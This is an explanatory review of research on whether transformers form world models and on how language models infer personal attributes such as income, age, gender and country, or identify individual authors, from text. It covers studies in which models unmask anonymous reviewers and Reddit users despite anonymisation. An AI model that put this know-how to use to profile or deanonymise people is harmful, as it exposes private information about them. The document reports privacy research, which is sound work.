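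The main experiment used taxi routes in Manhattan. Each training sequence gave an origin, a destination and a list of turns, such as "N, NW, E". One model learned from shortest routes, another from shortest routes on a map with altered street lengths, and a third from random wandering. Almost every turn the models predicted was legal. The first model found the true shortest route between new pairs of places 97 percent of the time, and a probe identified the taxi's current intersection with 91 percent accuracy.

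The researchers then used two stricter tests. In the compression test, two routes lead to the same intersection with the same destination, so a model with a coherent map should accept the same continuations after both. In the distinction test, the routes end in different situations, and some continuations are legal after only one of them. The model should accept those continuations after that route and reject them after the other. On compression, the shortest-route model scored 0.10 out of 1 and the random-walk model 0.50. On distinction, the random-walk model scored almost perfectly, but the shortest-route model identified only a fifth of the continuations that distinguish the two situations.

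Vafa and colleagues also drew the street map implied by the random-walk model's routes. It contained streets running in impossible directions and flyovers across other streets. Adding random errors to correct routes at the model's error rate produced a map much closer to the real one, so occasional errors alone didn't explain these flaws. In a separate test of detours, replacing about one turn in a hundred with a random legal turn reduced the shortest-route model's share of valid routes from 99 to 69 percent. Replacing one turn in ten reduced it to 8 percent.

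On the same tests, the Othello model trained on random games did well, but one trained on championship games usually treated two openings differently even when they led to the same board. Expert games cover only a small part of the possible positions, so they may teach a model less about the rules.

### Did the taxi lose the map or its place on it?

Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, examined the random-walk model's activations and reached a different conclusion. They found a direction in the activations for nearly every intersection, and could identify 99.6 percent of intersections with at least 90 percent accuracy. They then put the taxi one move from its goal and edited the activations to place it at another intersection, from which a different move would reach the goal. The model chose the correct move for the new location in 93 percent of cases,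 compared with 8 percent when the researchers inserted random intersections and none without an edit.

They also found a separate "compass" that encodes the direction of the destination. When they removed it, the taxi still made legal turns but rarely reached distant destinations.

Beckmann and colleagues argue that the model has an accurate map but sometimes loses track of the taxi's location. It packs thousands of intersections into a small part of its activations, so their representations overlap. On long and unusual journeys, the signal for the current location weakens, and the signal for a wrong intersection can override it. Beckmann and colleagues examined 94 pairs of routes that had failed the compression test. In every pair, the model had located the taxi correctly at the end of both routes and failed later, on difficult continuations. When they strengthened the correct location signal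 after every move, the compression score rose from 0.52 to 0.69, and the share of legal journeys rose from 91.5 to 97.3 percent.

This reply is convincing for the random-walk model, although the repair left many failures, but it doesn't hold for the other models. In the shortest-route model, Beckmann and colleagues could identify only 12.7 percent of intersections with 90 percent accuracy. That model could still give nearly perfect directions with a working compass and a poor map.

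### Orbits without gravity

Another test looks at what a model learns easily. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained a transformer on the positions of planets in 10 million simulated solar systems. Its predictions of the next position had an R² above 0.9999. Newton's law, which generated the orbits, says that the force between a planet and its sun is

F = G·m₁m₂/r²,

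where m₁ and m₂ are their masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. The researchers trained the model a little further to output this force, on the reasoning that a model already using Newton's law should pick up the task quickly. Its answers were poor. They then searched for the formula that best described its answers in five samples of solar systems, and got five different formulas. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19·m₁)), which doesn't depend on distance at all. A comparison model that had direct access to the masses, positions and velocities recovered the correct law every time.

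Vafa and colleagues also tested a transformer trained on Othello games. They gave it further training on small, made-up tasks whose answers depended only on the board. After this training, a model that represents the board should give the same answer for any two games that reach the same position. The transformer did so at a rate of 0.70, and its earlier training on Othello games had not raised that figure. When they trained models to write out the whole board, the boards often contained mistakes but still allowed exactly the right next moves. They concluded that the models had an inductive bias (a tendency to generalise in a particular way) towards the set of legal moves instead of the board.

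This is consistent with the edits to Othello-GPT, because a model can use a board representation for the task it was trained on without using it to learn a new task. Predicting an orbit also doesn't require knowing the force behind it. Kepler could predict planetary positions from ellipses long before Newton explained why the orbits were elliptical.

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) found in *From Kepler to Newton* that transformers can learn either the ellipse of an orbit or the force that produces it. They traced part of the earlier failure to the input format. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 separate tokens, so the model had to learn from scratch which positions were close together, and it learned this only roughly. Liu and colleagues used continuous coordinates instead and added noise during training. When the model could see 100 past positions, linear probes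 recovered the dimensions of the ellipse almost perfectly (R² of about 0.998) and the force less well (about 0.9). When it could see only two, the probes recovered the force better than the ellipse, with an R² of about 0.999 for the force. The model that saw 100 positions made better long-range predictions.

These results come from probes alone, and no edits tested whether the model used either quantity. Still, they suggest that the variable a model learns depends on the information available to it, and that the more scientifically fundamental variable may not be the best predictor. Similarly, a language model with a long conversation as input might predict a user's next words from the user's habits and favourite topics, with little need for a variable for income.

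### Collections of local rules

Vafa and colleagues also cite a finding that Othello-GPT works by a "bag of heuristics", a large collection of rough rules. Researchers who examined its neurons in 2024 found one rule that applies when someone has played A4, and B4 and C4 are not empty. It raises the model's estimate that the discs on B4, C4 and D4 belong to the opponent. The rule is wrong when one of those discs belongs to the player about to move, and later layers usually correct the mistake. The researchers also found hundreds of neurons that respond to specific patterns that make a particular move legal. They thought the model probably used only such rules, but could not rule out that it also used a single compact procedure.

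A model can build a world model out of rough local rules. Although Othello-GPT's use of such rules seems to fit the surface reading, the rules contribute to a shared representation of the board, and the editing experiments show that this representation affects the moves. There may also be no tidier method, because replaying a game can take up to 60 sequential steps and the network has only eight layers, so it has to make many checks in parallel.

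Othello-GPT has some shortcuts that bypass its internal representation of the board. Nanda and colleagues found that, from about the middle of the game, the model often computed the correct legal moves in an earlier layer than the complete board. As the board fills up, a larger share of the empty squares are legal moves, so a simpler rule may be enough. But editing the internal board late in the game still changed the predictions correctly, with only 0.11 errors per position, so the model seems to use the board and the shortcuts together.

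### A perfect probe for a variable the model doesn't use

In *When Generative Models Act as Simulators*, Brodjian, Hobley and Perona (2026) asked when researchers can edit a variable that a probe can read. They trained identical transformers on four versions of Othello. In some versions, players could place a disc next to any disc of their own colour, and in some, discs never flipped. The probe score below runs from 0, for a guess that ignores the model, to 1. The edit score runs from −1, if the model's predictions still fit the original board, to +1, if they fit the edited one.

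| Placement rule | Discs flip? | Linear probe score | Edit score, linear steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Yes | 0.98 | +0.82 |
| Next to own colour | Yes | 0.95 | +0.35 |
| Next to own colour | No | 0.99 | −0.23 |
| Standard | No | 1.00 | −0.95 |

In the last version, each square always receives the same colour, so knowing that a square is occupied is enough to know its colour. The model never needs to represent colour separately, and a probe can recover it perfectly even from an untrained network. The third version is more puzzling because its legal moves do depend on colour. Brodjian and colleagues suggest that simpler rules give the model more ways to predict the next move without representing the full board.

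The researchers are cautious about interpreting failed edits, because a failure may mean only that they chose the wrong direction. They also trained models on a simulated world of two moving discs, seen as a single row of pixels. Steering along the probes failed there, but a second method, which learned to produce whole activations from the positions of the discs, succeeded. In one version of this world, making the model predict the next view before it knew the camera position raised the edit score for steering from +0.21 to +0.55. A variable seems easier to control when many different predictions depend on it. By the same logic, a general estimate of income is more useful to a model that has to answer questions about laundry, dentists and holidays than to one that only discusses laundry.

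*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) separates a weak sense of "world model", in which a probe can read the state of the world from the model, from a strong one, in which the representation is also coherent, causally used and able to support generalisation. It concludes that the evidence for language models mostly supports the weak sense. But a single model can be too mixed for either label. The shortest-route taxi model used a variable for direction but had a poor one for location, and Othello-GPT used a representation of the board alongside shortcuts. A chatbot's "model of its user" could be just as mixed. The chatbot may use a variable for age, have one for income that a probe can read but the chatbot doesn't use, and guess education from spelling, so researchers have to test each attribute separately.

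### From a board to a person

*MetaOthello* (Chawla, Hall and Lovato, 2026) is the game experiment closest to the problem of inferring a person. It trained transformers on pairs of games with different rules. In one pair, the same opening moves could be legal in both games but leave different discs on the board. The best prediction then follows the mixture formula, with the two games in place of types of writer, and the models came close to it. They used largely the same board representation for both games, and steering a representation of the game's identity in the middle layers changed which rules the model applied.

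However, there were only two games, and once the game is known, the moves determine the board completely, so a probe can aim for 100 percent accuracy. The laundromat message doesn't determine its writer's income. With the invented figures used earlier, an ideal reader would be 89 percent sure that the writer was short of money. If a probe scored 89 percent on messages like that, its errors on the other 11 percent would not be evidence of a defect in the model. For real text, nobody knows the best possible score, and writers can pretend to be richer or poorer than they are.

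The rules of Othello also determine exactly how the legal moves should change when a disc changes colour, but researchers have to decide for themselves how advice about washing two shirts should change when the user's income falls by half. The compression test is hard to apply to personal attributes for a similar reason. Two games that reach the same board allow the same next moves, but two people with the same income will write different things if one is writing about laundry and the other about football.

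Attributes are also harder to isolate than discs. A researcher can flip one disc and leave the other 63 squares alone, even if the resulting position could never occur in a game. In text, income is correlated with age, education and place, so a direction that a probe learns for "low income" may also represent "young" or "left school early". If steering along that direction changes the model's advice, the researcher still has to find out which of these attributes caused the change.

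## How much can models infer about a person from text?

In 2024, researchers gave GPT-3.5, then a widely used OpenAI model, essays that users of the dating site OkCupid had written about themselves in 2012. The model had to guess each person's gender, sexual orientation and ethnicity, and whether they had a college education and were over 30, from about 300 words of their writing. The researchers recorded the probability it gave each possible answer.

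They scored these probabilities with the Brier score. It compares the model's probability for each possible answer with 1 if the answer is correct or 0 if it is wrong, and adds up the squared differences. If the model gives 0.8 to "female" and 0.2 to "male" and the author is a woman, the score is (0.8 − 1)² + (0.2 − 0)² = 0.08. If the author is a man, it is 1.28. A perfect score is 0, the worst is 2, and a model that always answers fifty-fifty scores 0.5. The baseline in the table gave every author the same probabilities, based on how common each group is.

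| Attribute | Baseline | GPT-3.5 | GPT-3.5, calibrated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 0.50 | 0.27 | 0.17 |
| Education | 0.58 | 0.27 | 0.28 |
| Ethnicity | 0.44 | 0.27 | 0.28 |
| Age | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.31 |
| Sexual orientation | 0.29 | 0.42 | 0.18 |

GPT-3.5 identified gender correctly 86 percent of the time and sexual orientation 67 percent of the time. The baseline for orientation was right 93 percent of the time because most authors were straight. After calibration, which rescales a model's probabilities to fit known answers, the scores for age and orientation went from worse than the baseline to better. This suggests that the model had picked up some information about both, but that its probabilities were too high or too low.

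Leaving out essays with words that gave away the author's gender lowered accuracy on gender only from 90 to 88 percent. The researchers didn't apply such a filter to the other attributes. In one published example, the author mentions moving to California after finishing an undergraduate degree, which nearly reveals their level of education.

### Income on Reddit

Staab, Vero and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Memorization*, had already tested nine models on 520 Reddit profiles containing 5,814 comments. GPT-4 did best, with a correct first guess for 85.5 percent of the labels and a correct answer among its first three guesses for 95.2 percent. Accuracy was 97.8 percent for gender, 86.2 percent for location, 78.3 percent for age, 71.6 percent for occupation and 67.8 percent for education.

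Income was the hardest attribute to infer. The model answered correctly in 25 of 40 cases (62.5 percent), so the true rate could plausibly be from about 47 to 76 percent. The correct answer was among the model's first two guesses 87 percent of the time. Some of its mistakes were small, such as guessing an income below $30,000 for someone with no income.

The Reddit users never reported their own attributes, so Staab and colleagues labelled the profiles by reading the comments, using web searches and the names of the forums, which the models didn't see. They could assign an income to only 53 of the 520 people, and were reasonably sure of 40 of those. The scores therefore measure how often GPT-4 agreed with a careful human reader who had found some evidence. A model could probably work out the income of a randomly chosen Reddit user much less often.

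The researchers also ran the comments through a commercial anonymisation tool that blanked out places, people, organisations, dates, ages, numbers and sums of money. GPT-4's accuracy on location fell from about 86 to 55 percent. Across the attributes tested, accuracy fell from 85 to 44 percent on the labels that humans had found easiest, but only from 69 to 62 percent on the hardest. The tool had removed the words that most of the easy answers depended on, but it missed the hints that the hard ones relied on.

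### What word counts had already achieved

Researchers were predicting personal attributes from social media long before today's chatbots. *Personality, Gender, and Age in the Language of Social Media*, published in 2013, used status updates from about 75,000 Facebook volunteers, who had each written about 4,100 words on average. A model given only how much each person used 2,000 automatically generated word groups identified gender with 87.5 percent accuracy, compared with 62 percent for guessing "female" every time. Its age predictions had a correlation of 0.80 with true age. A later model trained on similar data reached 91.9 percent accuracy for gender and a correlation of 0.84 for age.

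GPT-3.5's 86 percent on dating profiles is therefore no better than a word count can achieve, although the tasks differ. But the word-count classifier needed training data from tens of thousands of labelled people and thousands of words about each new person, while GPT-3.5 had 300 words and no training for the task.

Preoţiuc-Pietro, Volkova and colleagues (2015), in *Studying User Income through Language, Behaviour and Affect in Social Media*, predicted the income of 5,191 Twitter users. Predictions based on counts of words in 200 groups had a correlation of 0.608 with income. Adding features such as follower numbers and emotional tone raised the correlation to 0.633, so the model explained about 40 percent of the variation in income. The average error was £9,535. The average income was about £32,500, according to *Predicting Twitter User Socioeconomic Attributes with Network and Language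 Information* (2018), which reused the data.

These users hadn't reported their incomes either. Preoţiuc-Pietro and colleagues searched Twitter profiles for job titles and assigned each person the average British pay for that type of job, so every hairdresser in the data had the same income of £10,793. The word groups that best predicted income included politics, charities and web analytics. A classifier could do well on this data by recognising people who talk about their work, even if it couldn't tell a rich hairdresser from a poor one.

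### Both methods on the same people

Staab and colleagues compared GPT-4 with entries to PAN 2018, a competition to predict the gender of Twitter users from 100 tweets each. The best text-only entry, trained on 3,000 labelled users, was right 82.2 percent of the time. GPT-4 was right 90.2 percent of the time without such training. The comparison is not quite fair because the two were tested on different users. The organisers had kept the final test set private, so Staab and colleagues tested GPT-4 on 1,900 users from the training set.

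Zaman and Garimella (2026), in *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, compared the language model Llama 3.3 with XGBoost, a conventional classifier trained on features of chat histories, on the same people. They used the complete ChatGPT histories of 1,057 users in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan, who had reported their age, gender and country, and removed messages in which users disclosed such facts. They measured performance with the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of a model's guesses for a group that are right with the share of the group's members it finds.

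| Attribute | Always the most common answer | XGBoost | Llama 3.3 | Share of headroom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age bracket | 0.23 | 0.48 | 0.51 | 6% |
| Gender | 0.52 | 0.64 | 0.76 | 33% |
| Country | 0.26 | 0.52 | 0.86 | 71% |

The last column applies Garg's formula, with XGBoost as the floor and a perfect score as the ceiling. A perfect score is probably out of reach, so the true shares are likely to be higher. The language model's advantage depends on the attribute. It was large for country, where world knowledge helps and writing in Portuguese identifies a Brazilian. There was almost no advantage for age, and Llama 3.3 didn't correctly identify any of the 59 users aged 45 or over.

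The model also predicted monthly income for 212 of the Indian users, scoring 0.56 from ChatGPT histories and 0.62 from Google searches. Of the six attributes tested, only age and voting preference scored lower than income, and they did so with every data source.

### Attribute inference since 2025

Newer models don't always improve on these early results. *LLM Recommenders Produce Demographic Inequality Through Content Preferences* (2026), a study with demographic data on 1,000 authors, tested how well models from several companies could infer eight attributes from the authors' posts. The models got gender right 69 percent of the time, against a reference rate of 54 percent, and political ideology 35 percent of the time, against 31 percent. For the other six attributes, they did no better than the reference rate, or worse. These results are probably lower than Staab and colleagues' 85 percent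 largely because of the choice of text. Staab and colleagues chose forums where people were likely to reveal personal details and kept only the attributes that a human could identify.

Models that can browse the web can also collect the evidence themselves. In *Web-Browsing LLMs Can Access Social Media Profiles and Infer User Demographics*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2025) gave OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 the X (formerly Twitter) usernames of 1,384 survey participants who had reported their age, gender, socioeconomic status and politics. The researchers describe the models' accuracy as moderate to high. However, profiles also show a name and usually a photograph, and in tests with dummy accounts the models used both to guess gender and politics. A correct answer may therefore not depend on anything the person wrote.

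### Naming the author

Current models have improved most at identifying the individual author of a text. In an early sign of this ability, a version of GPT-4 named the prolific online essayist Gwern, with 92 percent confidence, as the author of a 300-word comment. In *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) tested this ability on 18,677 texts. The models saw one text at a time, with no web access, list of candidates or other samples of the author's writing.

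The largest set was 15,136 anonymous reviews written for ICML 2020, a machine-learning conference. Neither the reviews nor who wrote each one had ever been made public. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 named the right reviewer for 55.5 percent of them. A random pick from the conference's public list of 3,672 reviewers would be right less than once in 3,000 tries. When the researchers gave Fable 5.2 that list, its accuracy on a sample of 2,000 reviews rose from 55 to 76 percent.

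Fable 5.2 also named the account behind 31 percent of recent Reddit comments. It did worse on short texts, naming the author of 14 percent of stories under 500 words but 43 percent of those over 4,000. Its stated confidence helped predict whether it was right. When it was at least 25 percent confident, it was right 87 percent of the time.

The model can sometimes narrow the mixture of writers described earlier down to a single person, but that doesn't mean it can describe a stranger equally well.

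### Stated facts, topic and style

Some texts nearly state the personal attribute being inferred. More than a third of the 1.24 million messages in Zaman and Garimella's original data contained personal information, most often about work or education. In an example from Staab and colleagues, a commuter mentions waiting to make a "hook turn", a traffic manoeuvre associated with Melbourne, and GPT-4 names the city. In another, the writer recalls watching the 1969 moon landing at the age of six, so a reader can work out the writer's age by subtraction. Such near-statements also help methods based on word counts. On Facebook, "my wife" and "my girlfriend" were among the phrases that best identified men.

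Academic reviewers can reveal who they are by citing their own papers. Desai and colleagues found that Fable 5.2 identified the reviewer in 80 percent of public reviews with such citations, but in only 17 percent of the rest. Few reviews contained these citations, so they can't explain most of the model's correct identifications.

The topics of text a person has seen can reveal something about them, even if they wrote none of it. *When Ads Become Profiles* (2025) gave Google's Gemini the advertisements that Australian users had seen online. Gemini placed users in the right age group 41 percent of the time, about twice as often as it would have by always guessing the most common group. The users' writing style can't have contributed. But advertisers choose whom to target, so Gemini may partly have recovered guesses that advertising systems had already made.

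Desai and colleagues used 34 recent papers on language technology to separate topic from the rest of a text. When they gave Claude Opus 5.5 five keywords about a paper and asked for two researchers who worked on that problem, it named one of the paper's authors 12 percent of the time. With the title and abstract, it did so 53 percent of the time. When it had the main text and had to name the author, it was right 76 percent of the time. The keywords alone clearly don't account for that accuracy, but the main text contains technical details and citations as well as style, so we can't attribute the improvement to style alone.

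The researchers also had Gemini rewrite texts to disguise the author's style while keeping the content. Accuracy fell from about 41 to 15 percent for one set of private reviews, but Opus 5.5's accuracy on papers fell only from 35 to 31 percent. So style, or some detail lost in the rewriting, mattered a lot for the reviews, while content was enough to identify most of the papers the model could identify at all.

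Writing style can also mislead models. In *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?*, Lee (2026) asked six models to match three short exam answers about happiness to their writers, who were 17, 28 and 45. The 17-year-old had written formally and cautiously, while the 45-year-old had joked about hockey tickets. Random matching would get a third right. Claude Fable 5 got 94 percent right and GPT-5.6 Sol 63 percent. Grok 4.5, GPT-4o and DeepSeek V4 got between 23 and 35 percent, though their average confidence was 73 to 88 percent. These three usually attributed the teenager's answer to the 28-year-old woman.

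When the models had to estimate the teenager's age without the three options, Fable 5 came within three years of 17, or gave a range that included it, 26 percent of the time. The three weakest models never did. These results show that a good score on a multiple-choice test may depend on ruling out the alternatives. They can't show how often models misjudge age in general, because the hundreds of runs used the same three texts and Lee chose answers that ran against expectations.

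### Memory of texts and memory of people

Most public text from before a model's release could be in its training data, possibly next to the author's name or profile. Staab and colleagues checked for this by giving models the start of each of 720 Reddit comments and asking them to complete it. The models reproduced almost nothing except material such as well-known jokes and web addresses. The OkCupid researchers tested GPT-3.5 on a newer collection of student essays, which it could not have seen in training. Its accuracy at inferring gender fell from 90 to 80 percent. The students had written on set topics rather than about themselves, which may explain the whole drop.

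These checks test for memory of particular texts, but a model may also remember the person. Desai and colleagues asked models to rate how familiar they were with a name on a scale from 0 to 3. Fable 5.2 identified none of the ICML reviews by people it rated 0 and 76 percent of those by people it rated 3. On Reddit, its accuracy was 2 percent for accounts with no other activity in the forum over the past year and 69 percent for those with more than 500 posts. The reviews were private, but many reviewers had published papers from which a model could learn their writing style and research topics.

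Tests of attribute inference can be misleading if a model recognises the author of a new comment, because it can then recall the author's job or gender instead of inferring it. Checking that the comment is new doesn't rule this out. Recognition probably had little effect on the early results for ordinary Reddit users, since GPT-4 was much weaker than current models, but tests of current models should report results separately for writers the model doesn't recognise.

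### Guesses from base rates

A model can also score well by guessing the most common answer. Of the 212 Indian users in Zaman and Garimella's smaller group, 174 were men. Llama 3.3's F1 score for gender was 0.88, but guessing "male" for everyone would have scored 0.74. In the larger group, the model typically settled on the right gender within the first 5 percent of a man's messages, compared with 20 percent for a woman's. A model that assumed every user was male until something suggested otherwise would produce the same pattern, so the gap doesn't show that the model infers gender faster for men. Guessing "adult" would likewise be right for most participants in Alizadeh and colleagues' study, because the category covered everyone from 25 to 64 and the median age in the original survey was 33.

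A model can also use base rates to infer one attribute from another. In a separate experiment, Staab and colleagues gave GPT-4 only census entries, such as occupation, marital status, sex and area of residence, and no text by the person. It predicted income almost as well as a classifier trained on roughly 100,000 census records. So a model that correctly guesses a Reddit user's income may have found the person's job in the comments and guessed the typical salary for it. That would be a reasonable inference, but it would fail for someone whose pay is unusual for the job.

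### What a correct guess leaves open

Llama 3.3 identified users' countries much better than XGBoost did from the same text, so it must have used something XGBoost lacked. That could have been a large store of facts about places. For example, "hook turn" suggests Melbourne through a single association between a phrase and a city, which is what the surface reading describes. A model with enough such associations could score very well without any shared variable for the person.

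Other successes require a model to combine evidence. Fable 5.2 identified one reviewer for the journal *Nature Sustainability* from three clues: the reviewer described themselves as a wellbeing researcher, expressed a specialist view on economic growth and happiness, and used British spelling with slightly non-native syntax. Each clue fits many people, so the model had to combine them to arrive at one name.

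The prompt told the model to list its observations before naming anyone, so it may have combined the clues in its written reasoning rather than in an internal variable that formed as it read. For Reddit accounts that Fable 5.2 knew only slightly, increasing the reasoning effort from lowest to highest raised accuracy from 8 percent to 38 percent. A chatbot that needs that much reasoning to identify someone may have no comparable estimate when it gives a quick answer about washing shirts.

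In nearly all these tests, researchers also asked directly for the attribute or the name. One exception is an experiment in which Desai and colleagues had Opus 5.5 write Reddit comments in the style of particular users, given only a username and a forum. Opus 5.5 then tried to identify the user being imitated. Among accounts it rated as familiar, it succeeded at least once for 45 percent of those it had recognised from their real comments, but for only 4 percent of those it had not. What the model had learned about a user seems to help it both recognise and imitate that user, as a shared internal variable would. But the same model wrote and judged the imitations, and a remembered list of the user's favourite phrases and subjects could produce the same result.

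## Do probes read a model of the user or the user's wording?

*Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes a chatbot, built on Meta's Llama-2-Chat-13B, with a panel beside the chat window. After every message, the panel displayed an estimate of the user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status, which linear probes computed from the chatbot's activations. Users could also pin an attribute to a value such as "male", and the chatbot would rewrite its answer. The researchers presented the probes as evidence that the chatbot has an internal "user model".

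The researchers found no suitable collection of real conversations with users whose attributes were known, so to train the probes they had GPT-3.5 and Llama-2-Chat itself generate 13,900 conversations, including the user's side. For socioeconomic status, the prompt named a class and included the instruction "Make sure the conversation reflects this user's socioeconomic status." Half of these prompts allowed the generator to leave the status unstated, while the other half required it to convey, implicitly or explicitly, that the user belonged to one class and not to the other two. For education, about a third of the prompts included a suggestion that the user might mention a diploma or degree.

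As a check, the researchers asked GPT-4 to guess the attributes from the finished conversations. Its guesses matched the assigned labels 95 percent of the time for status, 93 percent for gender and 88 percent for age. The mismatches on age were mostly between neighbouring groups, such as children and adolescents. They gave no figure for education, because GPT-4 often couldn't determine it unless the user had stated it.

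The laundromat user wanted clean shirts and accidentally revealed that they were short of money, whereas the generators of these conversations were following an instruction to make the user's class show.

### Reading probes and control probes

Chen and colleagues trained two kinds of probe. For reading probes, they ended the conversation with the start of a chatbot reply, "I think the socioeconomic status of this user is", and recorded the activations at its last token. For control probes, they added nothing and recorded the activations at the last token of the user's last message. At each layer, they trained a separate linear probe for each group on the 5,120 activations, using 80 percent of the conversations, and tested it on the rest.

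The control probes bear more directly on whether the model represents the user. A reading probe detects what the model computes after the text has raised the subject of the user's class. In ordinary use nobody raises it, so the model's advice to the laundromat user about shirts could depend on income only if the model already had an estimate of income when it started to answer.

The table gives each probe's accuracy at its best layer and the share of steering attempts that succeeded when the researchers used the probe's weights as the steering direction.

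| Attribute | Reading probe accuracy | Control probe accuracy | Steering, reading probe | Steering, control probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 0.98 | 0.96 | 90% | 100% |
| Gender | 0.94 | 0.91 | 80% | 93% |
| Education | 0.96 | 0.93 | 87% | 100% |
| Socioeconomic status | 0.97 | 0.95 | 93% | 97% |

Accuracy generally rose from the early layers to the later ones, which Chen and colleagues took as a sign that the probes weren't simply picking up the raw text. But accuracy would rise with depth even if the probes picked up only a count of telltale words. A reading probe always takes its input from the position of the token "is", which enters the network as the same list of numbers in every conversation. Information about the user can reach that position only as attention brings it from earlier tokens, layer by layer.

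The probes recovered information that the chatbot left out of its replies. When the researchers asked Llama-2-Chat for the user's gender, it refused in 88 percent of conversations and answered correctly in only 10 percent. When they forced it to begin its reply with the options, followed by "I think the gender of this user is", it was right 86 percent of the time. In one example, the middle layers favoured the correct gender, and the last two layers replaced it with a refusal.

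### Steering the answers

For the steering experiment, Chen and colleagues wrote 30 questions per attribute whose answers might depend on it. The questions on status included which three car brands would suit the user, and how to get from Los Angeles to Hawaii. They added the control probe's direction to the activations at each of ten layers, with a strength of 8, for every token of the answer. For each question, they generated one answer steered towards low status and one steered towards high status. They then had GPT-4 pick which was aimed more at, for instance, an upper-class user. GPT-4 matched the answers correctly for 29 of the 30 questions on status, where guessing would succeed half the time.

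Some of the changes were not obvious. Without steering, the chatbot offered both direct and connecting flights to Hawaii. With status set to low, it falsely said there were no direct flights. With status set to high, it recommended Mercedes-Benz, BMW and Audi, and opened with "Good day to you, sir/madam!" As the researchers steered more strongly, it suggested more expensive cars and New York apartments. A chatbot steered towards little schooling described DNA as "a special book". One person who tried the dashboard asked for a ten-day itinerary in the Maldives and got only eight days after setting the status to low.

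A direction that changes answers about flights, cars and rents the way a smaller budget would is much closer to a concept than an accurate probe is, and no n-gram classifier could produce such an effect. However, the researchers picked questions on which they expected the attribute to matter, and GPT-4 only had to tell two answers apart. A direction for "cheap" versus "expensive", or for plain versus formal language, could pass this test without representing anything about the user. Also, the fact that the model responds to a large added vector doesn't show that its ordinary answers depend on that direction.

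For all four attributes, the reading probes were more accurate than the control probes but worse at steering the model. Chen and colleagues suggest that the reading probes steer worse because their directions push the activations outside the range the model normally produces.

The researchers also had 19 people use the dashboard. After six turns, the probes identified age, gender and education correctly 78 percent of the time on average. The researchers couldn't check socioeconomic status because they hadn't asked participants about it. One man noticed that the chatbot kept suggesting dresses and that the dashboard listed him as female. Chen and colleagues saw several cases like this, in which the dashboard was wrong about the user but matched how the chatbot treated them. This would happen if the probes and the chatbot's answers drew on the same internal variable, but it could also happen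 if both reacted to the same words. Some errors seemed to follow single remarks. After one woman wrote that she didn't own any dresses, the probes classed her as a man with some schooling.

### Scoring a probe against its floor

Garg's way of scoring probes, in *How High Is 0.6?*, puts the accuracies in a different light. Let T be the property a probe predicts, I everything the model received as input and O some simple description of that input. The floor for a numerical property is then

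floor = 1 − E[Var(T | O)] / Var(T),

which is the share of the variation in T that the best possible prediction from O would remove. The ceiling is the same expression with I in place of O. U stands for the share of the headroom that the probe recovers. For categories such as social class, accuracy takes the place of explained variation. A U of 0 means that the probe does no better than the simple description, and a negative U means that it does worse.

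Take Gurnee and Tegmark's probe of the largest Llama-2 model, which predicted the coordinates of places around the world with an R² of 0.91. Garg tried to predict the same coordinates from nothing but how often each run of two to four characters occurs in the name, and reached 0.61. The best possible score is unknown, so Garg set the ceiling to 1, which gives

U = (0.91 − 0.61) / (1 − 0.61) = 0.77.

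The probe therefore recovered about three quarters of what spelling leaves unexplained. Garg treats these values as approximate, because setting the ceiling too high can only lower a positive U, and a better classifier of names could raise the floor, which would also lower U. For places in New York City, spelling scored 0.33 (95 percent confidence interval 0.29 to 0.37). The largest model's score of 0.36 lies inside that interval and gives a U of 0.04. Many of the names contain a borough or a number, so a probe can score that well without a map of the city.

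### The same conversations without a language model

Garg then trained classifiers on sequences of one or two words and of two to four characters from Chen and colleagues' invented conversations, giving less weight to sequences that appear in most conversations. The best classifier was linear in every case.

| Attribute | n-gram floor (95% interval) | Reading probe | U, reading | Control probe | U, control |
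|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 0.98 (0.97–0.99) | 0.98 | 0.11 | 0.96 | −0.78 |
| Gender | 0.92 (0.89–0.94) | 0.94 | 0.27 | 0.91 | −0.09 |
| Education | 0.97 (0.96–0.98) | 0.96 | −0.24 | 0.93 | −1.17 |
| Socioeconomic status | 0.96 (0.95–0.98) | 0.97 | 0.14 | 0.95 | −0.43 |

Every reading probe's score lies within the interval for the n-gram classifier, and every control probe's score is below the classifier's own.

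The U values are Garg's. Recalculating them from the rounded scores would give 0.25 instead of 0.14 for the reading probe on socioeconomic status, because rounding has a large effect when the headroom is so small. Garg's figures imply a floor of about 0.965 for status, which means the n-gram classifier got only 21 of the 600 test conversations wrong. The reading probe got roughly three more right than the classifier did. On education, the control probe's U of −1.17 corresponds to an accuracy only about four points below the floor. Garg therefore recommends comparing the raw scores here.

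If anything, the comparison favours the probes, because Chen and colleagues reported each probe's accuracy at the layer that did best on the test conversations, whereas Garg selected the classifier using separate conversations.

The n-gram classifier also agreed with the age labels 98 percent of the time, ten points more often than GPT-4 did. The classifier only computes a weighted sum of word fragments, so its advantage more likely comes from its training data than from a better understanding of age. It had thousands of labelled examples showing how two particular generators portray a child, an adolescent or a pensioner, while GPT-4 had to rely on general knowledge about people. The probes were trained on those labels too, so some of their accuracy could also come from learning how the generators portray each age group.

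The classifier could identify the attribute without the chatbot's replies. When Garg gave it only the user's messages, it did about as well, with scores from 0.91 to 0.98.

The published accuracies therefore can't establish that Llama-2-Chat has a user model. Garg also says that the n-gram result doesn't show that the model lacks one. The probes could be reading either a model of the user or the user's wording, and conversations whose wording reveals the user's attributes are a poor test of which. The n-gram result also doesn't bear on the steering experiment, which measured what happened when the researchers changed the activations.

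Chen and colleagues ran one test on text by real people, giving Llama-2-Chat five comments from each of 3,044 Reddit users who displayed their gender beside their names. Without further training, the reading probe for gender reached a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracies for men and women) of 0.85, so it had learned more than the two generators' habits. The control probe reached only 0.70, compared with 0.91 on the invented conversations. Chen and colleagues think it did worse because the invented users never made requests that looked like a set of Reddit comments.

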